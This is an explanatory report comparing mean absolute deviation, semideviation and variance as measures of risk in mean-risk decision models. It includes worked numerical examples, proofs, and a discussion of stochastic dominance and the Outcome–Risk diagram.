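# Mean absolute deviation and semideviation as measures of risk, compared with variance

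## Uncertain payoffs and the ways to measure their spread

The mean absolute deviation and the mean semideviation measure how far an uncertain payoff tends to land from its average. Decision theorists, economists and investors use such measures to rank gambles. A common method scores a gamble by its mean payoff, which represents reward, minus a penalty for spread, which represents risk. Since the 1950s, the usual measure of spread has been the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) or its square root, the standard deviation. The two absolute measures average the distances without squaring them.

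A payoff here is a random gain X, where larger values are better. *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1997) gives the examples of an investment return, a firm's profit and the number of lives a policy saves. The mean μ = E[X] is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Ranking payoffs by the mean alone is simple, but it treats a certain 60 and a coin flip between 1,060 and −940 as equally good. In *Portfolio Selection*, the economist Markowitz (1952) also objected that this rule never makes a diversified portfolio better than all undiversified ones. An investor who maximises only expected return puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return, and if several tie, a mixture of them is no better than any one alone. Since people do diversify, and have good reason to, Markowitz rejected the rule both as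 a description of investors and as advice to them. He replaced it with a rule that counts expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable.

### Six measures of spread

All six measures below are based on the deviation X − μ, the payoff minus its mean. Three of them use only the shortfall, max(μ − X, 0), which is how far the payoff falls below the mean, or zero if it doesn't.

- Variance: σ² = E[(X − μ)²]
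- Standard deviation: σ = √E[(X − μ)²]
- Mean absolute deviation (MAD): E|X − μ|
- Semideviation: E max(μ − X, 0)
- Semivariance: E[max(μ − X, 0)²]
- Standard semideviation: √E[max(μ − X, 0)²]

A payoff of $100 with probability 0.5, $60 with probability 0.3 and −$40 with probability 0.2 has a mean of $50 + $18 − $8 = $60.

| Outcome | Probability | Deviation from 60 | Probability × distance | Probability × squared distance |
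|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | +40 | 20 | 800 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −40 | 0.2 | −100 | 20 | 2,000 |

The fourth column adds up to the MAD, 40, and the fifth to the variance, 2,800. Only the bottom row is below the mean, so its entries in those columns are the semideviation, 20, and the semivariance, 2,000. The square roots of the variance and semivariance are the standard deviation, 52.9, and the standard semideviation, 44.7.

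The variance and the semivariance are in squared dollars, a unit with no everyday meaning. Their square roots are in dollars, as are the MAD and the semideviation.

The standard deviation is never smaller than the MAD, because squaring gives larger distances extra weight before the square root returns the result to dollars. In *Volatility*, Estrada (2026) relays Goldstein and Taleb's argument that even finance professionals mistake the standard deviation for the MAD and so underestimate risk. Here, someone making that mistake would take 52.9 to be the average distance from the mean, which is actually 40.

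### Why the semideviation is half the MAD

In the table, the outcome above the mean and the outcome below it each contribute 20 to the MAD. The two sides contribute equally for every payoff with a finite mean, however lopsided, and the proof takes three steps.

Let U = E max(X − μ, 0) be the average excess above the mean and L = E max(μ − X, 0) the average shortfall below it, which is the semideviation. Any deviation X − μ equals its excess minus its shortfall, so U − L = E[X − μ] = 0, and therefore U = L. Since either the excess or the shortfall is always zero, the absolute deviation is their sum, and the MAD is U + L = 2L, twice the semideviation.

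The argument does not require a symmetric distribution. Probability-weighted deviations from the mean cancel by definition, so a 0.2 chance of landing 100 below the mean can balance a 0.5 chance of landing 40 above it. *MAD Risk Parity Portfolios* (Ararat, Cesarone and colleagues, 2021) gives the same proof but defines the one-sided measure by the excess above the mean, which would be an odd choice for a measure of risk if the two sides could differ.

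Downside-only and two-sided absolute deviation therefore differ only in scale. They rank any set of payoffs in the same order, and a decision maker who switches from one to the other and adjusts the penalty to match will always make the same choices.

Squared deviations need not balance in this way. The variance is the sum of a part from below the mean and a part from above. These parts are equal when the payoff is symmetric, but in the example they are 2,000 and 800. Reflecting the example about its mean gives a payoff of 20 with probability 0.5, 60 with probability 0.3 and 160 with probability 0.2, so a small chance of a windfall replaces the small chance of a loss.

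| Measure | Example payoff | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 60 |
| MAD | 40 | 40 |
| Semideviation | 20 | 20 |
| Variance | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Standard deviation | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Semivariance | 2,000 | 800 |
| Standard semideviation | 44.7 | 28.3 |

Most people would prefer the mirror image, which cannot lose money. Of the measures in the table, only the semivariance and its square root have different values for the two payoffs. The semideviation is the same for both, even though it counts deviations on only one side of the mean.

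A familiar complaint about variance is that it counts good surprises as risk. Estrada cites Oracle's shares, whose annual volatility (the finance word for standard deviation) was 91.7% over 1995–2004, mostly because of a gain of 289.8% in 1999. Replacing the MAD with the semideviation does not address this complaint at all. The semideviation adds up only shortfalls, but it measures them from the mean, which depends on the good outcomes too. Suppose the best outcome in the example rises from 100 to 200. The mean rises to 110, the outcome of 60 is now 50 short of it, and −40 is 150 short, so the semideviation rises from 20 to 45 although no outcome has become worse. The semivariance also rises, from 2,000 to 5,250, so squaring the shortfalls below the mean does not fully address the complaint.

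Shortfall measured from a fixed target does not depend on the size of the top prize. In this example, the average shortfall below zero is 0.2 × 40 = 8 whether the top prize is 100 or 200. But the half-MAD identity no longer holds, because it depends on the mean as the reference point. The average distance from zero is 76, and half of that is 38, whereas the average shortfall is 8. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński acknowledge the case for fixed targets but prefer the mean because, they argue, a criterion that already uses the expected outcome as its reward should count every outcome below it as risk. All six measures here use the mean as the reference point.

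For broad stock portfolios, the gap between one-sided and two-sided squared measures is often small. Estrada ranked 47 national stock markets and 65 industries by volatility, and again by the square root of the average squared loss below zero. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97. However, each of those markets and industries averages the returns of many shares, while a single gamble as lopsided as the example involves no such averaging.

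### Subtracting the spread from the mean

The penalised mean of a payoff is μ − λD, where D is one of the measures of spread and λ, the penalty weight, is the amount of mean that the decision maker will give up to avoid one unit of spread. With the semideviation as D and λ = 0.5, the example scores

60 − 0.5 × 20 = 50.

A certain payoff has no spread, so its score equals its value. This decision maker therefore rates the gamble equal to a sure 50. The gamble scores higher than a sure 45 when 60 − 20λ > 45, which holds for any λ below 0.75.

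The MAD is twice the semideviation, so a weight of λ/2 on the MAD expresses the same attitude to risk as a weight of λ on the semideviation. In the example, a weight of 0.25 on the MAD again gives 60 − 0.25 × 40 = 50. Some papers use the semideviation and others use the MAD, so a limit on λ stated for one measure is off by a factor of two if applied to the other.

Other measures have no fixed conversion between them. A weight of 0.5 on the standard semideviation gives the example a score of 37.6 and its mirror image 45.9, whereas the semideviation gave both 50. No single change of weight converts one pair of scores into the other, and using the same λ on two different measures does not mean applying the same caution.

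When D is in dollars, λ is a pure number, but a weight on the variance has units of "per dollar". With λ = 0.01 per dollar on the variance, the example scores 60 − 28 = 32. Recording the same payoff in cents multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000, so the weight must shrink to 0.0001 to keep the ranking the same. Doubling every outcome doubles the MAD but quadruples the variance. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* that variance does not scale in proportion to the payoff. The doubled gamble scores 120 − 112 = 8 under the variance penalty, compared with 32 before. Under the semideviation penalty it scores 100, twice the original 50. Either result could be reasonable. A person might well take a gamble for small stakes and refuse it for large ones, and the two kinds of penalty imply different assumptions about how the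 stakes affect that choice.

If one payoff has at least as high a mean as another and no more spread, it scores at least as well for every positive weight λ. The efficient set is what remains after discarding the payoffs that lose such comparisons, and λ determines which point in it is chosen. Markowitz observed that an investor who cares about standard deviation instead of variance still chooses from the same efficient set, since sorting portfolios by a number or by its square root gives the same order. The MAD and the semideviation also share an efficient set, because the MAD is twice the semideviation, but this set may differ from the one for the standard deviation.

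### Names that collide

MAD can also stand for median absolute deviation, which is the median of the observations' distances from their own median. In the numerical software MATLAB, the function "mad" returns either the mean or the median version, depending on a setting.

Wikipedia's *Median absolute deviation* uses the numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 9, whose median is 2. Their distances from 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 7, and the median of these distances, the median absolute deviation, is 1. The mean absolute deviation around the mean of 3.57 is 2.37. Replacing the 9 with 900 would leave the median absolute deviation at 1. This stability is useful to a statistician who suspects a typing error, but it is a defect for a decision maker, since a rare extreme outcome may be the whole reason to worry about a gamble.

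A third quantity, the mean distance from the median, lies between these two. For the seven numbers it is 15/7, or 2.14. Luo and colleagues list it separately from the MAD and point out that the median minimizes the average distance, so this figure can never exceed the MAD. The distances below the median add up to 2 and those above it to 13, so they don't split evenly between the two sides as distances from the mean do. In the three-outcome example, the mean of 60 is also a median, so both average distances are 40.

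The term "semideviation" is also ambiguous. Estrada uses it for the square root of an average squared shortfall, as do Luo and colleagues. In this report, "standard semideviation" always means that quantity with shortfalls measured from the mean. Luo and colleagues also warn that some authors define semivariance as a conditional average, taken over only the cases where the payoff is at or below its mean. In the example, such cases have probability 0.5, so the conditional semivariance is 4,000 instead of 2,000.

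### How the measures entered decision theory

Markowitz's 1952 article "Portfolio Selection" put variance at the centre of portfolio theory, but he had doubts about it early on. His 1959 book of the same name devotes its ninth chapter to semivariance. According to Estrada, Markowitz kept using the standard deviation because of "cost, convenience, and familiarity", though he recognised its limitations. On receiving the 1990 Nobel prize in economics, he said that semivariance "seems more plausible than variance as a measure of risk", because it concerns only adverse deviations. Estrada adds that cost and convenience are hardly obstacles with modern computing.

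The absolute deviation took longer to come into common use. Markowitz considered it in 1959 as one of several alternatives to variance, and William Sharpe used it in portfolio analysis in 1971. *Mean-Absolute Deviation Portfolio Optimization Model and Its Applications to Tokyo Stock Market* (Konno and Yamazaki, 1991) made it a standard tool. Konno and Yamazaki used it in place of variance because it reduces the choice of a portfolio to a linear program, which computers of the time could solve for more than 1,000 stocks. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński then gave a justification unrelated to computing by connecting both semideviations to stochastic dominance, the ranking of payoffs on which all risk-averse maximisers of expected utility agree.

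## What absolute deviation and variance each respond to

The gap between the MAD and the standard deviation depends on how much the distance |X − μ| between a payoff and its mean varies.

For any random quantity, the average of the squares minus the square of the average is its variance, which cannot be negative. Applying this to the distance |X − μ| gives

σ² = MAD² + Var(|X − μ|).

The MAD therefore never exceeds the standard deviation σ. In the earlier example (100, 60 or −40 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the distances from the mean are 40, 0 and 100. Their mean is 40 and their variance is 1,200, so the variance of the payoff is 40² + 1,200 = 2,800.

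The mean absolute deviation equals the standard deviation only if the payoff is always the same distance from its mean. This is true of a certain payoff, where the distance is zero. The only other case is a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, since unequal probabilities would move the mean away from the midpoint.

A tighter limit applies to lopsided payoffs. Let β be the probability that the payoff reaches its mean or better. Van Eekelen, den Hertog and van Leeuwaarden (2019), in *MAD dispersion measure makes extremal queue analysis simple*, show that

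MAD ≤ 2√(β(1 − β)) × σ.

The proof starts from the average excess above the mean and the average shortfall below it, each of which is half the MAD. The excess is positive with probability at most β, so its average square is at least (MAD/2)²/β. Likewise, the average squared shortfall is at least (MAD/2)²/(1 − β). The two average squares add up to the variance, and rearranging gives the limit. The factor in front of σ is 1 when β is 0.5 and 0.2 when β is 0.01, so a gamble that exceeds its mean one time in a hundred has a MAD of at most a fifth of its standard deviation.

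### The ratio for common shapes

| Payoff | MAD ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Even two-point gamble | 1 |
| Uniform (equally likely anywhere in an interval) | 0.866 |
| Normal (the bell curve) | 0.798 |
| Laplace (sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal) | 0.707 |
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavier tails still) | 0.637 |
| A one-in-a-million prize | 0.002 |

The last two rows come from *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) by Nassim Taleb, a professor of risk engineering and a prominent critic of the standard deviation. In his extreme case, one of a million equally likely outcomes is a gain of 1,000,000 and the rest are losses of 1. The MAD is 2, and the standard deviation is 1,000.

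The normal ratio takes one integral. Write z for the deviation from the mean. Its density is exp(−z²/2σ²) ÷ (σ√(2π)), and the two sides of the mean contribute equally, so

MAD = 2 ∫₀^∞ z exp(−z²/2σ²) dz ÷ (σ√(2π)).

The integral equals σ², because −σ² exp(−z²/2σ²) has the integrand as its derivative and rises from −σ² at z = 0 to zero at infinity. Therefore

MAD = 2σ² ÷ (σ√(2π)) = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.798σ.

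The middle expression is twice the variance times the density at the mean. According to Elezović (2026), in *The mean absolute deviation of the classical discrete distributions*, von Bortkiewicz observed in 1923 that this formula is exact for normal, exponential and gamma distributions. An exponential payoff with mean 1 has variance 1 and density 1/e at its mean, so its MAD is 2/e, or 0.736. The formula fails for a uniform payoff between 0 and 1, where it gives 1/6 but the MAD is 1/4.

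The ratio of the MAD to the standard deviation is the same for every normal payoff, so the two measures rank normal payoffs in the same order. The same holds within any other family of payoffs that share one shape and differ only in centre and width. The two measures can rank payoffs differently only when the payoffs have different shapes.

### How finance professionals read "volatility"

For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the MAD. Daniel Goldstein and Taleb used this factor in 2007 to test whether people who work with risk can tell the two measures apart. Goldstein's blog, Decision Science News (2007), gives the wording of the question and the number of respondents, 87, who were investment professionals and graduate students in financial engineering.

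The question described a stock with an average return of zero that moves by 1% a day on average, in absolute value. Respondents had to give its daily and yearly standard deviations, assuming normal returns and 256 trading days a year. The 1% is a mean absolute deviation, so with normal returns the daily standard deviation is about 1.25%. Multiplying by √256 = 16 gives about 20% for the year.

According to Taleb, almost everyone answered 1% for the day, and the most common answer for the year was about 16%. Respondents could state the formula for the standard deviation correctly when asked, but few understood their mistake when the researchers pointed it out. The yearly answers add little independent evidence, since 16% is the mistaken daily figure multiplied by 16. It is also the correct yearly MAD under the question's assumptions, so the respondents knew how to convert a daily figure into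 a yearly one but started from the wrong measure.

Mistaking the mean absolute deviation for the standard deviation understates the standard deviation by 20% if returns are normal. Actual market returns have heavier tails, and Taleb puts their daily standard deviation at up to 1.7%. At 1.7%, an answer of 1% would be 41% too low.

Taleb (2014) argues in a short essay, *Standard Deviation*, that scientists should retire the measure from common use because people given a standard deviation treat it as a MAD. He illustrates the difference between the two measures with five daily temperature changes: −23, 7, −3, 20 and −1. Their average size is 10.8, and he gives their standard deviation as 15.7. But squaring the changes, averaging the squares and taking the root, as he describes, gives 14.1. His 15.7 comes from dividing the sum of squares by four instead of five, a common correction for small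 samples.

The survey is good evidence that many readers think they are getting a MAD, which is a reason to report one, or at least to label the number clearly. It does not help decide which measure should be used to rank gambles, because respondents did not choose between gambles.

### Two gambles with the same MAD

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare two gambles, each with a mean of zero. The first pays +20 or −20 with equal probability. The second pays +1,000 with probability 0.01, −1,000 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing.

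| Measure | ±20, even chances | ±1,000, probability 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 20 | 20 |
| Variance | 400 | 20,000 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 141 |

A decision maker who scores each gamble by its mean minus a multiple of its MAD is indifferent between the two gambles. Increasing the multiple doesn't change this, because it lowers both scores equally. Yet someone with savings of 500 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ruin from the second gamble and none from the first.

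The tie arises because the MAD depends only on the average outcome on each side of the mean and the probability of landing there. Suppose the first gamble's loss of 20, which has probability 0.5, is replaced with a loss of 1,000 at probability 0.01 and an outcome of zero at probability 0.49. The average over that half is still −20. Doing the same to the gains produces the second gamble without changing the MAD. Choulakian (2020), in *Mean absolute deviations about the mean, the cut norm*, quotes Yitzhaki and Lambert's objection that absolute deviations achieve their robustness by "omitting the information on the intra-group variability".

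Variance squares each outcome's distance from the mean, so an extra dollar of distance adds more to the variance when the outcome is already far away. If the mean stays fixed, moving an outcome with 1% probability from $20 to $21 away from it adds 0.41 to the variance, while moving it from $1,000 to $1,001 away adds 20.01. Either move adds $0.01 to the MAD.

The tie looks worse in light of a theorem that van Eekelen and colleagues use to find the longest possible average waiting times in queues. For payoffs with a given mean, MAD, and lowest and highest possible values, the theorem gives the distribution with the largest expected value of any convex function (one that curves upwards). This distribution puts probability only on the two extremes and the mean. For a mean of zero, a MAD of 20 and limits of ±1,000, the probability at each extreme is 20 ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 0.01, which is exactly Ogryczak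 and Ruszczyński's second gamble. A risk-averse person's utility curves downwards, so the same distribution gives the smallest expected utility. The second gamble is therefore the worst for every risk-averse person of all payoffs within those limits that share its mean and MAD, yet a MAD penalty ranks it equal to the others.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński conclude that the criterion "dramatically needs some additional regularization" and propose breaking ties by choosing the gamble with the smaller standard deviation. This settles the choice between these two gambles only because they tie exactly. If every outcome of the ±1,000 gamble were one cent higher, its MAD would still be 20 but its mean would be 0.01, so it would rank higher at any penalty weight and the tie-breaking rule would not apply.

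The argument against squared measures is that rare outcomes can dominate them even when nobody knows the probabilities of those outcomes well. Suppose a gamble is the ±20 coin flip 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise pays +1,000 or −1,000 with equal chances. The rare event raises the MAD from 20 to 20.98, or 5%, but raises the standard deviation from 20 to 37.4, or 87%. If the event's true probability is 1 in 500, the MAD rises to 21.96 and the standard deviation to 49.0. An analyst could easily be wrong by a factor of two about the probability of an event that may never have occurred in the data. A ranking of gambles by standard deviation may therefore mostly reflect the analyst's guess about that probability.

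But the MAD is stable here only because doubling the chance of losing 1,000 barely changes it. If the probabilities are known, as in Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's pair, they contain no error to guard against, so this stability is a fault. If they are guesses, the MAD gives a steadier description of ordinary variation, but the rare loss needs separate attention, for instance through a limit on the worst outcome.

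People's perception of risk may not follow either measure. *What Drives Risk Perception?*, a survey experiment with 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries, presented return distributions with equal means but different variance, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (roughly, heaviness of the tails). Only skewness systematically affected how risky the professionals thought the returns were. Replacing a payoff with its mirror image changes neither the MAD nor the variance, so this result favours neither measure.

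### Payoffs with infinite variance

Rare outcomes can make the variance infinite even when the MAD is finite. Suppose the probability that a payoff exceeds x is x^(−1.5) for all x ≥ 1, a case of the Pareto distribution often used for wealth and insurance claims. The payoff is never below 1 and has a mean of 3. Its MAD is twice the average excess over 3, counting lower payoffs as zero, which is 4/√3, or about 2.31. But payoffs up to M contribute 3(√M − 1) to the average squared payoff, which grows without limit as M increases, so the variance is infinite.

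The exponent, here 1.5, is the tail index. A tail index between 1 and 2 gives a finite mean but an infinite variance (Segers, 2014, *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean*). The MAD is finite whenever the mean is, because |X − μ| never exceeds |X| + |μ|. With a tail index below 1, the mean is not finite either, so measures based on it cannot be used.

A variance penalty with any positive weight gives such payoffs a score of minus infinity. The Pareto payoff therefore ranks below a guaranteed payoff of zero, even though it always pays at least 1. With a penalty of 0.25 times the MAD instead, it scores 2.42. Its semivariance is also finite, at 1.86, because no outcome is more than 2 below the mean. If the heavy tail were on the side of losses, the semivariance would be infinite, but the semideviation would still be 1.15.

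Real payoffs usually have a ceiling, and any payoff with both a floor and a ceiling has a finite variance, but that variance can depend heavily on where the ceiling is. If the Pareto payoff is capped at 1 million, its variance is about 4,000, and if it is capped at 100 million, about 40,000. The MAD is 2.31 in both cases. An analyst using the variance would therefore need to know the ceiling precisely, even though the uncapped payoff exceeds 1 million only once in a billion times.

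### Changing the stake and adding gambles

Variance has a practical advantage when a decision maker combines independent payoffs. For example, someone betting $1 on a coin flip can put more money at risk by doubling the stake or by adding a second, independent coin.

| Gamble | MAD | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin at $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One coin at $2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two independent coins at $1 each | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

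Doubling the stake on a coin toss quadruples the variance, but adding a second, independent toss at the same stake only doubles it, because variances of independent payoffs add. They add because the square of the sum of two deviations equals the two squares plus twice their product, and the product averages zero when the payoffs are independent.

The second coin does not raise the MAD at all. After the first coin the player is $1 up or $1 down, and the second coin moves the total to $2 from the starting point or back to zero. The average distance is still $1. A third coin raises the MAD to 1.5, because it moves away from zero any total that had returned there, and a fourth leaves it at 1.5. De Moivre's eighteenth-century formula, which Elezović (2026), in *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation*, extends, gives the exact value for any number of coins.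 In N tosses with probability p of heads, the MAD of the number of heads is

2ν(1 − p) × (probability of exactly ν heads),

where ν is Np rounded up to a whole number. For two fair coins, ν = 1 and the result is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 heads, or $1, since swapping a tail for a head changes the winnings by $2. For 100 coins the MAD is $7.96 and the standard deviation is $10, close to the normal ratio.

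The MAD of a sum can't be calculated from the separate MADs alone. The coin has a MAD of $1, and so does a gamble that pays +$100 or −$100 with probability 0.005 each and otherwise nothing. Yet two independent copies of the gamble have a combined MAD of $1.99, while two coins have a combined MAD of $1. The combined MAD is at most the sum of the separate ones, a property that Luo and colleagues include in their definition of a coherent measure of variability. If the payoffs are independent, the combined MAD is also at least the larger of the two separate MADs.

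These numbers affect how much diversification lowers measured risk. Swapping one full coin for half-shares in two independent coins halves the MAD. The same swap with the rare gamble reduces the MAD by only 0.5%, even though it greatly reduces the chance of losing the full $100. The standard deviation falls by 29% in both cases.

Additivity also allows a decision maker with a variance penalty to judge independent gambles one at a time, because their scores add up to the score of the whole collection. Van Eekelen and colleagues suggest that the role of sums in queueing theory may explain why that field has favoured variance. But additivity also has the odd consequence that a decision maker who refuses one gamble must refuse any number of independent copies of it. Suppose a coin wins $1.40 or loses $0.60, so that its mean is $0.40 and its MAD and variance are both 1. With a weight of 0.5 on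 either measure, one coin scores −0.10, and the decision maker refuses it. A hundred independent coins have a mean of $40 and a variance of 100, so under the variance penalty they score −10 and are refused too, although the chance of losing any money overall is less than 2 in 100,000. Under the MAD penalty they score about 36, which is more sensible, but the decision maker can't assess one coin without knowing how many others are on offer.

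## When a penalty on spread selects an inferior gamble

A free gamble pays 10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so a decision maker who subtracts 0.25 times the variance from the mean scores it at 5 − 6.25 = −1.25. Declining scores zero, so this decision maker declines, even though the gamble offers a chance of winning 10 with no possibility of loss.

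A cautious person could reasonably take a safe 50 over a risky 60, but caution doesn't justify this refusal. Stochastic dominance distinguishes the two cases because it ranks one payoff above another only when every decision maker in a given class would agree.

### First- and second-order dominance

A payoff X dominates Y in the first order if, for every amount η, X is no more likely than Y to end up at η or below. Everyone who likes more money then weakly prefers X, whether they avoid risk or enjoy it. The free gamble dominates a certain zero. X can dominate Y and still pay less in some outcomes. For example, a bet that pays 11 if a fair coin lands heads dominates one that pays 10 if it lands tails, although the first bet pays less on tails.

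Second-order dominance looks at the average shortfall below η instead of the probability of landing there. Write

S(X, η) = E max(η − X, 0).

X dominates Y in the second order if S(X, η) ≤ S(Y, η) for every target η, and strictly dominates it if the inequality is strict for at least one target.

This condition holds exactly when every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who likes more money weakly prefers X. The average shortfall below η equals η − E min(X, η), and min(x, η) is the utility function of someone who values every dollar equally up to η and places no value on any beyond it. Weighted mixtures of these functions, and limits of such mixtures, give every increasing, concave utility function. A payoff that is at least as good under each of these functions is therefore at least as good for every risk-averse person.

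A guaranteed 50 dominates a coin flip between 40 and 60 in the second order but not in the first, because someone who enjoys risk may prefer the coin flip. Neither a guaranteed 50 nor a coin flip between 0 and 200 dominates the other, so the choice depends on a person's attitude to risk. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance. Below, "dominates" means second-order dominance unless otherwise stated.

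Sorting payoffs by mean and spread can leave dominated ones in the efficient set. Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska (2004), in *On Mean-Risk Models Consistent with Stochastic Dominance*, compare a guaranteed return of 1% with a return of 3% or 5% at equal chances. The second investment is better whatever happens, but the first has no spread, so it stays in the efficient set for every measure of spread. The risky return has a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the penalty subtracted from the mean is a weight times the standard deviation, the guaranteed return is selected only when the weight exceeds 3.

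### How variance and standard deviation fail

*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with four equally likely states. One gamble pays 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars in those states, and the other pays 1, 2, 3 and 5. With a weight of 1 on the variance, the score (mean minus variance) is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25 for the first gamble and 2.75 − 2.19 = 0.56 for the second, so the extra dollar in the best state lowers the score.

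Raising an outcome x that has probability p by a small amount d adds pd to the mean and about 2pd(x − μ) to the variance. With a weight of λ on the variance, the improvement therefore raises the score only if

x − μ < 1/(2λ).

According to Maccheroni and colleagues, mean–variance preferences make economic sense only for payoffs that never exceed their mean by more than this limit. At a weight of 0.25 the limit is 2, but the free gamble's prize of 10 is 5 above its mean. The earlier three-outcome example (100, 60 or −40) has the same problem. With a weight of 0.01 it scores 32, but raising its top prize from 100 to 200 increases its variance from 2,800 to 9,300 and lowers its score to 17.

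The same fault distorts how much of a risky asset an investor buys. In another example from Maccheroni and colleagues, an investor can borrow or lend at zero interest and hold one risky asset. The asset returns 5% in its best state, which has probability 0.1. With a weight of 5 on the variance of final wealth, the investor holds 2.08 times her wealth in the asset. If the best return rises to 50%, with the other returns unchanged, the holding falls to 0.25 times her wealth, and at 200% it falls to 0.06. Some reduction is defensible, since the investor can give up part of a large gain to lose less in the bad states. But the holding shrinks towards zero as the best return grows without limit.

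Their remedy is to cap the payoff before scoring it. They use the highest cap that leaves no outcome more than 1/(2λ) above the mean of the capped payoff. For the free gamble at a weight of 0.25, the cap is 4. The capped gamble pays 4 or nothing, so it scores 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the decision maker accepts it. In the portfolio example, the investor with the capped criterion holds 1.84 times her wealth in the asset whether its best return is 10% or 200%.

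Taking the square root of the variance removes the dependence on the size of the prize, but not the problem. Let a free gamble pay h with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its mean is ph and its standard deviation is h√(p(1 − p)), so its score is negative whenever

λ > √(p/(1 − p)), or equivalently p < λ²/(1 + λ²).

However small λ is, some probability p satisfies this. A decision maker with a weight of 0.5 on the standard deviation refuses every free prize with a probability below 20%. For a 10% chance of 1,000, the score is 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −50. With a weight of 0.1, the decision maker refuses only prizes with a probability below about 1%.

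These choices violate first-order dominance, so they conflict with the preferences of risk lovers as well as risk avoiders. According to *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance*, people do not commonly make them, so the criterion is a poor description of behaviour here as well as poor advice.

### The Outcome–Risk diagram

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński use a graph they call the Outcome–Risk diagram to analyse the problem. The horizontal axis is the target η, and the height of the curve is the average shortfall S(X, η) below that target. The calculation below is for a payoff of 100, 60 or −40 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

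No outcome is below −40, so the curve is zero up to that point. Between −40 and 60, only the worst outcome falls short, with probability 0.2, so the curve rises by 20 cents for each dollar added to the target. Between 60 and 100, outcomes with a total probability of 0.5 fall short, so the slope is 0.5. Beyond 100, every outcome falls short, so the slope is 1.

In general, the slope at η is the probability that the payoff is below η. The slope never exceeds 1, and it never decreases as η rises, so the curve bends upwards.

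Two straight lines bound the curve from below. The curve approaches the horizontal axis on the left, because outcomes almost never fall below a very low target. On the right, nearly every outcome falls short, so the average shortfall approaches η − μ, a diagonal line that meets the axis at the mean. The curve for a guaranteed payoff with the same mean follows these two lines and has a corner where they meet. The space between the curve and the lines therefore shows how much uncertainty adds to the average shortfall.

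| Target η | Average shortfall | Height of the lower boundary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 (the mean) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The vertical gap between the curve and the boundary is always largest at the mean. To the left of the mean, the gap is the height of the curve, which never falls as you move right. To the right of the mean, the boundary rises with slope 1 and the curve rises no faster, so the gap never widens. At the mean, the gap equals the semideviation, E max(μ − X, 0), which is 20 here.

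The variance is twice the enclosed area. In the example, the area left of the mean is a triangle with base 100 and height 20, so it equals 1,000. The triangle on the right has base 40 and the same height, so its area is 400. Doubling these gives 2,000 and 800, the parts of the variance from below and above the mean. The relation holds for every payoff with a finite variance, because an outcome x below the mean contributes a shortfall of η − x at each target η between x and μ, and adding these up gives (μ − x)²/2. Outcomes above the mean contribute to the area on the right in the same way.

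In the diagram, X dominates Y if the curve for X is nowhere above the curve for Y. X's mean must therefore be at least as high as Y's. If it were lower, X's right-hand diagonal would lie above Y's, and far enough to the right X's curve would also lie above Y's.

### The safe range for the semideviation

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's main result for the absolute measures is that if X dominates Y, the mean minus the semideviation is at least as high for X as for Y. Write μ(X) for the mean of X and L(X) for its semideviation, the height of its curve at μ(X). The proof is one chain of comparisons:

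L(X) = S(X, μ(X)) ≤ S(Y, μ(X)) ≤ S(Y, μ(Y)) + μ(X) − μ(Y) = L(Y) + μ(X) − μ(Y).

The first inequality is dominance at the target μ(X). The second moves along the curve for Y from μ(Y) to μ(X), which is no lower, and holds because the slope of the curve never exceeds 1. Rearranging the two ends gives

μ(X) − L(X) ≥ μ(Y) − L(Y).

An improvement that every risk-averse person welcomes can therefore raise the semideviation, but never by more than it raises the mean. When the top prize in the example rises from 100 to 200, the mean rises by 50 and the semideviation by 25.

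The result extends to any λ between 0 and 1, because the score μ − λL is a weighted average of μ and μ − L, with weights 1 − λ and λ. Neither quantity is lower for the dominating payoff, so the average isn't either. The MAD is twice the semideviation, so if it replaces L in the score, the result holds only for λ up to 1/2.

At λ = 1, the criterion is the mean minus the average shortfall below it. This equals E min(X, μ), the average payoff after cutting every outcome above the mean down to the mean. In the example, this is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40, the same as 60 − 20. If the cap were fixed at a level η, the criterion could never favour a dominated payoff, because min(x, η) is a risk-averse utility function. The cap here is the mean, and a dominating payoff has at least as high a mean, so its cap is never lower and the criterion still cannot favour the dominated payoff.

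Above 1, the guarantee fails. A free prize of h with probability p falls short of its mean ph with probability 1 − p, and the shortfall is then ph, so the semideviation is (1 − p)ph. The score is

ph × (1 − λ(1 − p)),

which is negative if p is below 1 − 1/λ. With a weight of 1.25 on the semideviation, a decision maker refuses free prizes with chances below 20%. A 10% chance of 100 scores 10 − 1.25 × 9 = −1.25. A weight of 1.01 leads to refusal only when the chance is below about 1%. No weight above 1 is safe for all payoffs, although at a weight slightly above 1 this type of mistake is rare.

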